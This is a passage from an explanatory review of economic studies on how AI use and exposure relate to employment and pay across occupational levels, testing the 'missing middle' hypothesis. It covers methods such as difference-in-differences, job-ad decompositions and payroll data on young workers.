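AIC and BIC are scores that penalise a model for each extra parameter, so that added complexity alone doesn't improve its score. AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so the skills-only model has (855.36 − 817.36) / 2 = 19 parameters. The same calculation gives 19 for the larger model, and BIC also gives 19 for both models.

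The two parameter counts cannot both be right, because the larger model has extra terms. The smaller model, as described, should have 13 parameters (nine skill components and four cut-offs), not 19. Adding the six usage measures would make 19, so the "skills only" column may already include them.

The pseudo R-squared values are also inconsistent. The skills-only model's value of 0.48 implies a baseline log-likelihood of about −786. With that baseline, a log-likelihood of −401.29 gives 0.49. A value of 0.54 would require a baseline of about −870, which is possible only if the 545 occupations were spread almost evenly over the five zones, but O\*NET has very few occupations in Zone 1.

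The improvement may therefore be due to chance. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 14.78, which is significant at the 5% level only if the larger model has at most seven extra terms. Mullens and Shen list fourteen terms that involve AI use. If none of the fourteen had a real effect, an improvement at least this large would still occur about 39% of the time. If AIC were penalized for all fourteen terms, it would be about 13 points worse in the larger model instead of 15 points better.

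The mistake could also lie in the log-likelihood. If 0.54 is correct and the baseline is −786, the larger model's log-likelihood should be about −362, and the improvement would be significant even with several dozen extra terms. The published figures are not enough to tell which number is wrong. Until someone reruns the analysis, which uses public data, it remains unclear whether including the type of use improves on skill ratings alone.

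Some support comes from Mullens and Shen's second method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up curved relationships. It put 67% of occupations in the right zone. Its importance scores were 0.046 for task iteration and 0.040 for directive use, compared with 0.201 for analytical skills and 0.144 for physical abilities. Type of use therefore seems to help predict preparation, but much less than skills do. Importance scores also don't give the direction of a relationship, so they don't show that automation-type use is more common in lower zones.

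### Other evidence on type of use

Later studies mostly compare jobs by pay or education instead of Job Zone, and they give the slope claim mixed support. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, analysed 1.9 million Claude queries from August 2025, about half of them from businesses' own software. They ranked 872 occupations by augmentation-type queries, ranked them again by automation-type queries, and compared salaries in the same tenth of each ranking. In the two highest tenths, occupations in the augmentation ranking paid more than those in the automation ranking. The gap reached $7,000 a year in the second-highest tenth, when the median occupation paid about $58,000.

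The direction of the gap fits the slope claim, but the gap is modest and the comparison is rough. The two groups probably overlap, because an occupation whose tasks attract many queries will rank high on both lists. Steele and Cruz also found that most tasks had similar numbers of both types of query. Only 223 of 17,659 tasks leaned heavily towards augmentation, and these were mainly teaching, counselling and scholarly writing. The queries also include personal use. The salaries are from 2022, so the gap cannot be an effect of AI on pay.

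Anthropic's June 2026 report gives a more direct sign that people stay involved in well-paid work. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in work-related chats about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in those about tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. But tasks from better-paid occupations also tended to use the most computing, as did the kinds of output that gave Claude the most freedom to decide, such as apps and websites. Well-paid work may therefore involve both more human effort and more delegation in the same conversation, which a scheme that labels each conversation as either automation or augmentation cannot capture.

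Evidence on AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, fits the slope claim less well. For *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 "skill files" from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file tells an agent how to do a recurring job, so writing one is a deliberate decision to delegate. They measured how similar in meaning the files were to each O\*NET task and averaged the results into an index for 748 occupations. The index runs from 0.041 for oral surgeons to 0.191 for computer programmers.

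The index does not fall steadily as education and pay rise, as it should if delegation were concentrated in less prepared jobs. An occupation that pays twice as much as another with the same education requirement scores about 0.025 higher. At the same pay, jobs that require a high school diploma or less score about the same as those that require a bachelor's degree. Only jobs that require a master's degree or more score clearly lower, by 0.031, and among these the index falls as pay rises. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may have more say over whether to automate it.

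This pattern seems to fit the hump claim better than the slope claim, but it does not contradict the slope claim outright. The index measures how much delegation matches an occupation's tasks, not what share of the occupation's AI use is delegation. The people who publish skill files are also mostly technical early adopters, which skews the index toward computing work.

The study tells us little about mid-skill jobs, because its regression has only three education groups and none for jobs that need a certificate or an associate's degree. An average for such a group would probably hide large differences between occupations. Web developers score 0.169 and embalmers 0.058, although O\*NET put both in Zone 3 in April 2025.

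The mix of types also changes quickly. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that directive conversations rose from 27% of the total in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. They suggest that new product features, such as memory and file creation, may explain the fall. Under the 2ACT coefficient, a rise of 12 percentage points in directive use lowers an average occupation's odds of being in a higher zone by about 27%. No job became easier to learn between January and August, so the coefficient describes how people used one product at one time.

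The 2ACT data also leave out business customers. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of businesses' use of Claude through their own software was automation, compared with about half of use on the chat product. Including business use could strengthen the slope claim, because businesses use Claude for more office work, or weaken it, because they also use Claude for many computing tasks.

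## Jobs and pay since 2022, by level of occupation

Because records of AI use cannot show whether anyone lost a job or missed a pay rise, economists compare occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of these comparisons find no clear effect on employment or unemployment. The results for pay conflict, with one study finding the largest losses among highly schooled workers and another among the lowest earners. Neither finds that workers in the middle lost most, but neither had a good way to test for that.

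### The before-and-after comparison

Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome, such as pay, changed in exposed occupations, and subtract the change in less exposed ones:

Effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Comparing each group with its own past removes permanent differences, such as lawyers earning more than waiters. Subtracting the unexposed group's change removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as inflation.

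Suppose average pay rose from $40 to $42 an hour in exposed jobs and from $20 to $21.60 in unexposed ones. Those are rises of 5% and 8%, so the estimated effect of exposure is −3 percentage points. But exposed workers gained $2 and the others $1.60, so in dollars the estimated effect is +40 cents. Economists normally use percentages for pay. The choice matters here because exposed workers earned much more to begin with.

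The method assumes that, without AI, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If pay in the unexposed jobs had already been growing 3 points faster over similar periods before 2022, the −3 would only continue that trend. Researchers can check the earlier years for such a trend, though groups that moved together in the past might still have diverged later for reasons other than AI. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes this problem.

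The method also measures only the gap between the groups. If AI cut pay by 2% in every job, the estimate would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) call this the "missing intercept" in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

AI may also affect the unexposed workers used as a comparison group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (Economic Innovation Group, 2025) describes a hypothetical firm with one high-skilled worker, who is exposed to AI, and two low-skilled workers, who are not. AI takes over a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that worker some of the others' tasks and lays off one of them. Comparing the two groups would suggest that AI had helped exposed workers, and looking for losses only in exposed jobs would miss the layoff.

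The main difficulty for the missing middle hypothesis is that the method sorts jobs by exposure rather than by level. Zone 3, for example, includes both paralegals, who count as exposed, and electricians, who count as unexposed. Testing the dip claim would mean comparing exposed with unexposed jobs within each of Zones 2, 3 and 4, and checking whether the estimated loss is largest in Zone 3. The studies described here group people by exposure, occupation, pay or schooling instead.

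### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Eckhardt and Goldschlag sorted US occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, using the ability-based scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The 0.64-point gap is more likely due to something else hurting the less exposed workers, who are less educated, lower-paid and 70% male, than to AI protecting the more exposed.

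The two researchers also found no sign that exposed workers were leaving the labour force, changing occupation or moving to less exposed work. Industries that employ many exposed workers had kept growing since the pandemic.

They then repeated the main analyses with four other exposure measures. On two of them, both based on language models' ratings of tasks, unemployment rose more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Across a fifth of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, that would be between 60,000 and 100,000 people. There was no such rise with the human ratings behind the 2023 exposure scores, so this small effect depends on who scored the jobs. Eckhardt and Goldschlag do not split the results by pay group or Job Zone.

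In a March 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers scored occupations by how often their tasks appear in work-related use of Claude, rather than by what AI could do. They gave full credit for automation and half credit for augmentation. They then compared the quarter of workers with the highest scores with the 30% whose tasks hardly appear, such as cooks and lifeguards. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

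This rules out a large effect but not a moderate one, because the study could detect only changes of at least about one percentage point. If white-collar workers had a recession as bad as that of 2007–2009, unemployment in the exposed quarter would double from 3% to 6%, which the study would detect. But a recession among mid-skill workers alone could go undetected. If a fifth of the exposed quarter worked in Zone 3 and unemployment doubled only for them, the quarter's overall rate would rise by only 0.6 points.

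The exposed quarter also mixes job levels. Its top-scoring jobs include computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers. In 2022 the group earned 47% more on average than the unexposed workers, and 17.4% of its members had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The study doesn't break down unemployment by pay or education.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, tracks changes in the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reports its findings for the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. The mix changed slightly faster than when computers and the internet were new, but the faster change began before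 ChatGPT. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale researchers say their method would detect large changes in the job market but could miss small ones. It could also miss a hollowing of the middle. If employers cut 500,000 clerks and hired 500,000 accountants, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs would stay the same, although the middle of the pay scale had shrunk.

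Average pay can mislead in a similar way. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations whose exposure to AI rose quickly with others that had similar workforces. Over three years, it finds no significant difference in employment or unemployment, but average hourly pay rose by about 2% in the occupations where exposure rose more. The increase came from changes in who held the jobs and how many were part-time. Suppose eight people in a team earn $40 an hour and two earn $20. If one of the lower-paid people leaves and the employer doesn't replace them, average pay rises from $36 to $37.78, though nobody's hourly pay has changed.

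The average AI exposure of advertised jobs fell after ChatGPT's release, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations advertised account for about 90% of the part of the fall that observed job characteristics can explain. Remote jobs, which tend to be highly exposed, also fell from 6.1% to 5.1% of advertisements, though many employers were calling staff back to the office in those years. A change in advertisements can take a long time to alter the much larger stock of existing jobs.

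The clearest signs of job losses relate to workers' age rather than the level of their occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but not among experienced workers in the same occupations.

### What happened to people who used AI in Denmark

Exposure scores and Claude's records don't show whether a particular worker used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided this problem by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to government records of earnings, hours and occupation, then compared people who used chatbots with people in the same occupation who didn't.

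After November 2022, earnings and hours changed by about the same amount for AI users and non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. There was also no effect for daily users or for people who said that AI saved them more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than non-users with similar characteristics, by about 9% if their employers encouraged AI use and 4% if they used it without encouragement, but these gaps existed before November 2022.

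This study is more informative than most about mid-skill jobs, because its 11 occupations cover several skill levels. Office clerks and customer support workers are medium-skilled on the ISCO-08 scale, while accountants, lawyers and teachers are at the highest level. None of the 11 had a statistically significant change in earnings. The estimates for single occupations are less precise than the overall result, so the study could have missed a loss of several per cent among clerks.

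The records did show that, by December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, a difference equivalent to roughly four full-time workers per hundred. The increase was largest for moves into IT support and clerical work, where employers seldom require a formal qualification. This fits Autor's hope that AI will let people do work they previously lacked the expertise for, and it is the opposite of what the dip claim implies for clerks. The switchers' earnings also grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but this is weak evidence of an effect of AI, since people usually change occupation when a better job comes along.

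Humlum and Vestergaard considered whether AI might also have affected non-users, which would hide some of its effect when users are compared with non-users. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of Denmark's total hours and earnings, and almost all non-users said that AI had not changed their pay. These are good reasons to believe that any such hidden effect was small. But the records stop in December 2024, before companies widely used AI agents, so they reflect the effects of chatbots.

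### Who lost pay

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, found losses that grow with schooling. They argue that schooling mostly supplies knowledge that people can write down and teach, which AI now supplies cheaply. In jobs exposed to AI, an extra year of schooling should therefore add less to pay than it used to.

To test this, they used 655,919 responses from 2018 to June 2026 to the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They compared the most exposed quarter of the workforce, such as software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters. They replaced pay in the formula with the return to schooling, which is the percentage by which pay rises with each extra year of education within an occupation.

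In exposed occupations, the return to a year of schooling fell from about 7.5% to 6.9%, while in unexposed ones it stayed at 1.7%. After rounding, the estimated effect is −0.55 percentage points. Before ChatGPT, someone with a bachelor's degree in an exposed occupation earned about 35% more than someone in the same occupation with only a high school diploma, and afterwards about 32% more.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a worker with a bachelor's degree and 15 years of experience in an exposed job earned about 3.2% less than they otherwise would have. The estimated loss is 0.55 percentage points smaller for each additional year of schooling.

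| Schooling of a worker in an exposed job | Estimated loss of pay |
|---|---|
| High school diploma (12 years) | 1.0% |
| Associate's degree (14 years) | 2.1% |
| Bachelor's degree (16 years) | 3.2% |
| Master's degree (18 years) | 4.3% |

In these figures, workers in the middle lost more than those below and less than those above. But the steady rise in losses comes from the model, which fits a straight line through all levels of schooling and so could not have shown a peak among people with associate's degrees. The 2ACT study has the same weakness.

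Other parts of the evidence are strong. The gap in returns was flat for four years before ChatGPT's release and narrowed in the first year after it. The researchers found no effect when they instead dated the change to January 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Leaving out computing jobs reduced the estimate only to −0.49, so layoffs at technology companies do not explain it.

The treatment of very high earners is a bigger concern. Until early 2023 the survey recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884.61 a week as earning exactly that amount. It then switched to recording the average pay of the top earners. About 11.5% of workers in exposed jobs were above the limit, against 0.7% in unexposed jobs. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the new figures without adjustment, the effect shrank from −0.55 to −0.09. When they applied the old limit to every year, it was −0.53. The second approach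 is sounder because it treats all years alike. Still, the result depends heavily on how top pay is recorded, and a 2026 working paper by Absawy, which used the same survey, found that the education premium had risen.

The comparison also leaves out the two middle quarters of the exposure ranking, which are not the same as the middle of the preparation scale. Workers' average schooling ranges from 10 to 14 years across the unexposed occupations and from 13 to 19 across the exposed ones, so an occupation whose workers typically have an associate's degree could be in either group or in neither.

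The other quarters are difficult to include in the analysis. When the researchers compared the least exposed quarter with the next one up, they found a fall in the return to schooling about as large as the main result, even though AI should have had little effect on either group. The gap between the two had been narrowing since before ChatGPT. In a similar comparison for moderately exposed jobs, this older trend could look like an effect of AI.

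### Apollo's finding about low earners

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who lost. Their employer, the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published the study in July 2026. They compared inflation-adjusted pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index.

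One study reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% among service workers, with no significant effect on top earners. If this is right, AI has hurt the bottom of the pay scale most, which would support neither the dip claim nor the U claim, since the U claim also predicts large effects at the top.

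By "a 6.7% decline in wage growth", Edlich and Slok must mean that pay ended up 6.7% lower than it would have been, not that it grew by 2.8% instead of 3%. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. On that reading, service workers lost 24.3% of their pay within about two years, which would be extraordinary.

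The sample is too small to support such a claim. Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese article that retells a CNBC story. That is an average of fewer than three in each of the four pay groups, so one unusual occupation could produce the result for low earners.

The pay data may not suit the purpose either. They probably come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual wage survey, which covers about 800 occupations. Each year's figures combine answers from three years, so the 2024 figures include some collected before ChatGPT's release.

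Data on pay changes in single occupations can be noisy. The table gives some of Apollo's figures for 2022 to 2024, as reported in IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026), which retells a Business Insider story.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Change in real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −6.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −1.5% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | −2.7% |
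| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | −5.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | Above 0.33 | +8.4% |
| Broadcast announcers and radio DJs | Low | −52% |

The largest fall among the highly exposed jobs is in computer programming, which is well paid. Radio announcers' pay fell by half, but they are barely exposed, so changes in the radio industry are a more likely cause than AI. A few swings this large can distort an average of 11 occupations.

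Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute accepts that AI could push pay down but thinks Apollo's sample is too small to be convincing. He also points out that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings elsewhere and raise demand for other workers. Part of the pay gap between exposed and unexposed jobs would then come from gains in the unexposed ones. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence so far that AI has significantly affected the pay of any industry or group, but he expects that in the United States the effects will eventually appear more in lower pay than in lost jobs.

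Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study is much better evidence than the other, because it uses data on individual workers, covers many more highly exposed occupations and includes several checks on earlier trends. Both studies could still be partly right. AI could narrow the pay differences between more and less schooled people who do the same exposed job, while holding down pay in a few low-paid occupations such as data entry.

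### Projections by wage group

Forecasts for the next decade give figures for each part of the pay scale, but they depend on assumptions about how fast employers will adopt AI. The consulting firm McKinsey has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI.

McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, September 2026) estimates that automation could reduce US demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth elsewhere could add more than 40 million. Most of the change would happen within occupations, but about 11 million people (range 6 million to 16 million) might have to change occupation. The researchers describe these figures as model outputs rather than measurements.

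More than 70% of the employment in declining occupations would be in the two lowest-paid fifths, and about 60% of the growth would be in the two highest-paid fifths. The top three fifths together would account for less than 30% of the decline, so most of the losses cannot fall in the middle fifth. Deming and colleagues found a similar pattern of skill upgrading between 2016 and 2022, with losses lower down and gains at the top.

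The same projection would look more like a dip in the middle if occupations were ranked by their 1980 wages. Many of the jobs McKinsey expects to decline are in office and administrative support, which 1980 rankings count as middle-wage work but which now falls mostly in McKinsey's lower wage fifths. McKinsey expects construction, also part of the traditional middle, to grow.

Clerks who lose their jobs might find it hard to move up. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certification, and Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining.

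Anthropic's researchers found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034 for every 10 percentage points of an occupation's work that people already do with Claude. People already do 67% of data entry keyers' work with Claude, which implies growth about four points lower over the decade than for an occupation with no recorded use. The 2023 scores of theoretical exposure had no such relationship with the bureau's projections.

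### Results by level

The table collects what each study shows about different levels of pay or preparation.

| Study and period | Breakdown by level | Lost | Gained | No effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag, US, 2022 to early 2025 | None by pay or Job Zone | Most exposed fifth, slightly, on two of five measures | Nobody clearly | Unemployment on the other three measures |
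| Anthropic, US, 2016 to early 2026 | None | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Unemployment in the most exposed quarter |
| Brookings, US, first 33 months after ChatGPT | None by pay or Job Zone | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark, to December 2024 | By occupation | Nobody clearly | Users who changed occupation | Earnings in all 11 occupations, including office clerks |
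| Levy Yeyati and colleagues, US, 2018 to June 2026 | By years of schooling | Highly schooled workers in exposed jobs | Not estimated by level | Not reported by level |
| Edlich and Slok, US, 2015 to 2025 | By pay quarter | Lowest-paid quarter and service workers | Nobody clearly | Pay of top earners, and employment |
| Ramírez and colleagues, US, next decade (projection) | By pay fifth | Two lowest-paid fifths | Two highest-paid fifths | Does not apply |

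Only the last three rows rank people by pay or schooling, and their results differ on who loses. Even these rows give no separate estimate for the middle. Edlich and Slok's headline figures cover the bottom and top quarters, and McKinsey's cover the two fifths at each end.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also found no significant effect. In the household survey for June to August 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. If AI mainly hurt people entering jobs in Zones 4 and 5, recent graduates should have lost ground to young people without degrees.

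### Explanations other than AI

White-collar work has weakened, whatever the cause. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth between 2005 and 2019 would imply, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

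The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. It is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million white-collar jobs expected on that trend. If growth had slowed after 2019 by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, for instance because the population is ageing, the gap would disappear. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on the trend. But "white-collar" covers both clerks and managers, so neither number shows which level lost the jobs.

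The report's researchers also name two possible explanations other than AI. Companies, especially in technology, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates also rose sharply from 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Both changes came at about the same time as ChatGPT and affected some of the jobs most exposed to AI. In a comparison that includes many programmers, the end of a hiring boom could therefore look like an effect of AI.

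Interest rates could also distort the comparison in the other direction. Builders depend on borrowing, and most construction work has low exposure to AI. If high rates reduce hiring there, unexposed workers do worse, and any harm from AI in exposed jobs is harder to see. Tariffs could have a similar effect, because they mostly affect factories and firms that move goods. Anthropic's researchers say trade policy and the business cycle make unemployment trends hard to interpret. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' checks on the pandemic and the technology downturn do not cover tariffs.

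These rival explanations matter particularly for the middle. The traditional middle-wage group combines office work, which is exposed to AI, with construction and factory work, which is exposed to interest rates and trade. If all three shrank together, the result would look like the dip the missing middle hypothesis predicts, but AI would explain at most the office part. Comparing clerks with electricians would not separate the causes, because each group would be losing jobs for a different reason.

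### The labour market in late 2026

The US labour market was improving slowly in autumn 2026, so AI had probably not caused a large wave of job losses by then. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Monthly figures vary widely, and first estimates can change considerably, as these revisions show.

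Layoffs were also rare. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reported fewer than 200,000 new claims for unemployment benefits a week in September. Job advertisements on Indeed had stopped falling year on year after almost four years of decline. Berger still saw risks from energy prices, higher long-term borrowing costs, and inflation that might lead to higher interest rates.

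Pay looked weaker than employment. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. Workers' share of non-farm business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI may have contributed, but the workers' share had been falling for decades, and pay growth was returning to normal after the unusually tight labour market of the pandemic.

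The mix of new jobs also held down average pay. High-paying technology and professional services firms were cutting staff, while hotels, restaurants and health care created most of the new jobs. Each industry employs people at different levels of preparation, so this pattern doesn't show that jobs grew at the bottom and shrank at the top, which would be the reverse of McKinsey's projection. Health care employs home aides and surgeons as well as medical assistants and respiratory therapists in Zone 3, so its growth could be adding mid-skill jobs even while office employers cut them.

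## What occupation averages hide

Most studies of jobs and pay since 2022 sort workers by occupation, so they can detect a shrinking middle only if people leave middle-ranked occupations or average pay there falls. But employers can also remove the middle from inside an occupation. They might cut the posts between trainee and supervisor, or stop promoting clerks into better jobs, while employing as many clerks as before.

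### Shifts between occupations and changes inside them

Economists separate the two kinds of change with a decomposition. Call a post mid-level if it ranks above trainee and below senior, whatever the occupation. Let s be an occupation's share of all workers, and m the share of its workers who hold mid-level posts. Multiplying s by m for each occupation and adding up the results gives M, the share of all workers in mid-level posts. Any change in M then has three parts:

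ΔM = Σ(Δs × m) + Σ(s × Δm) + Σ(Δs × Δm)

The between part, Σ(Δs × m), is the change that would have happened if occupations had grown or shrunk but kept their old mix of posts. The within part, Σ(s × Δm), is the change that would have happened if occupations had kept their size and only their mix of posts had changed. The interaction, Σ(Δs × Δm), comes from occupations that changed in both ways.

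Suppose a town has 1,000 workers in three occupations, and none of the occupations gains or loses anyone.

| Occupation | Workers, before and after | Mid-level posts before | Mid-level posts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 400 | 240 (60%) | 120 (30%) |
| Technicians | 400 | 200 (50%) | 180 (45%) |
| Accountants | 200 | 60 (30%) | 50 (25%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 350 (35%) |

Suppose mid-level posts fall from 50% of jobs to 35%, entirely within occupations. Each occupation loses 150 of these posts. Half become trainee posts, in which AI directs the work, and half become senior posts, whose holders check what AI produces. Total employment in each occupation stays the same, and so does average pay if trainees earn $20 an hour, mid-level workers $30 and senior workers $40. A study that tracked only these two measures would therefore show no change.

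Now suppose the town also loses 100 clerks and gains 100 accountants. The between part is −3 percentage points, because a smaller share of accountants than clerks hold mid-level posts. The within part is still −15, and the interaction is +2.5, because the steepest loss of mid-level posts now applies to fewer people. The share of mid-level posts falls by 15.5 points in total, and changes in the size of the occupations account for only three of those points.

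Economists usually test the missing-middle hypothesis only by comparing occupations with one another. If employers cut mid-level jobs within every occupation, workers would see a missing middle, but a ranking of occupations by pay or Job Zone would show no dip in the middle.

### Evidence from job advertisements

Job advertisements describe individual vacancies, so researchers can use them to measure both parts. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* does this for AI exposure, using 9.4 million American ads from January 2021 to June 2025. The study uses a language model to list the tasks in each ad and classify whether AI could substantially cut the time they take. It then groups the ads by occupation, industry and seniority, and applies the same three-part formula with exposure in place of mid-level posts.

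From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52% of the decline in exposure came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, 39.5% from changes in the tasks of comparable jobs, and 8.5% from the interaction between the two. Research that gives each occupation a fixed exposure score would miss the 39.5% that came from changing tasks. For intermediate posts, the closest these data come to a middle level, the job mix and task changes contributed almost equally. For senior posts, the changing mix of jobs accounted for 71% of the decline.

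These figures measure how exposed the advertised jobs are, so they don't show whether employers wanted fewer intermediate workers. Exposure had risen until early 2022, when technology firms were hiring heavily, and it partly recovered after 2023, so some of the decline may be due to the end of that hiring boom.

Chinese job ads suggest the opposite. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) extracted a list of 44,479 tasks from ads on China's five leading recruitment platforms and counted them in 752.6 million ads posted between January 2022 and June 2026. Occupations made up mostly of tasks that language models can do lost a large share of postings. Within the occupations that remained, the mix of tasks stayed about the same, and employers did not systematically remove the tasks that language models can do.

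Some of the disagreement may come from method. Chen and colleagues gave each task one fixed exposure score wherever it appeared. The American study had a model judge the tasks ad by ad, so changes in how employers word their ads could register as changes in exposure. The two labour markets also differ. Over longer periods, changes inside occupations clearly matter. Research on a century of American newspaper ads, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that most of the change in what workers do happened within job titles.

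Even when an occupation's tasks are stable on average, they can differ widely between low-paid and high-paid jobs with the same title. In Chinese job ads for accountants, bookkeeping makes up 68% of the tasks in the lowest-paid jobs and 49% in the highest-paid ones, where compliance and data analysis make up more of the work. The share of ads that ask for an intermediate accounting certificate rises with pay from 1.9% to a peak of 14.1%. If AI took over bookkeeping, the lowest-paid accountants would lose a larger share of their tasks than the highest-paid.

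For production workers, part of the traditional middle, AI exposure ranges from about 0.17 in the lowest-paid job ads to 0.48 in the highest-paid, which describe quality records and coordination instead of assembly. Java developers do nearly the same tasks at every level of experience, so an average describes them well. Researchers therefore need to check how much the jobs under a title differ before relying on the occupation's average.

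### Young workers in exposed occupations

Adding workers' ages to occupation data changes the results. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative fall in employment among AI-exposed workers aged 22 to 25, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

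After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had been in the exposed occupations, there were now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened by four percentage points in about a year. The 16% is not directly comparable because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm.

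The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Employment gap, November 2022 to June 2026 | Gap after adjusting for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
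| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the −17.9 estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the occupation totals. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

Adjusting for education halves the estimate for the youngest workers, and it is hard to know which figure to trust. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs is therefore close to comparing graduate with non-graduate jobs, and young workers in exposed jobs may have fared worse because of another problem in the graduate job market, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of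 AI's effect from the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

Age is not the same as job level, since a 24-year-old may be a software developer in Zone 4 or a paralegal in Zone 3. Splitting occupations by education gives the result closest to the missing middle hypothesis. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. This divergence extended to workers up to age 30, or up to age 40 in the November 2025 version. Where more than 70% have degrees, exposure made much less difference.

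Experience may therefore protect non-graduates less than graduates. This gives the dip claim some support, because many exposed jobs that don't require a degree are clerical. But the low-degree group covers jobs in Zones 1 to 3, so we can't tell from it where in that range the losses fell.

### Replies to the payroll study

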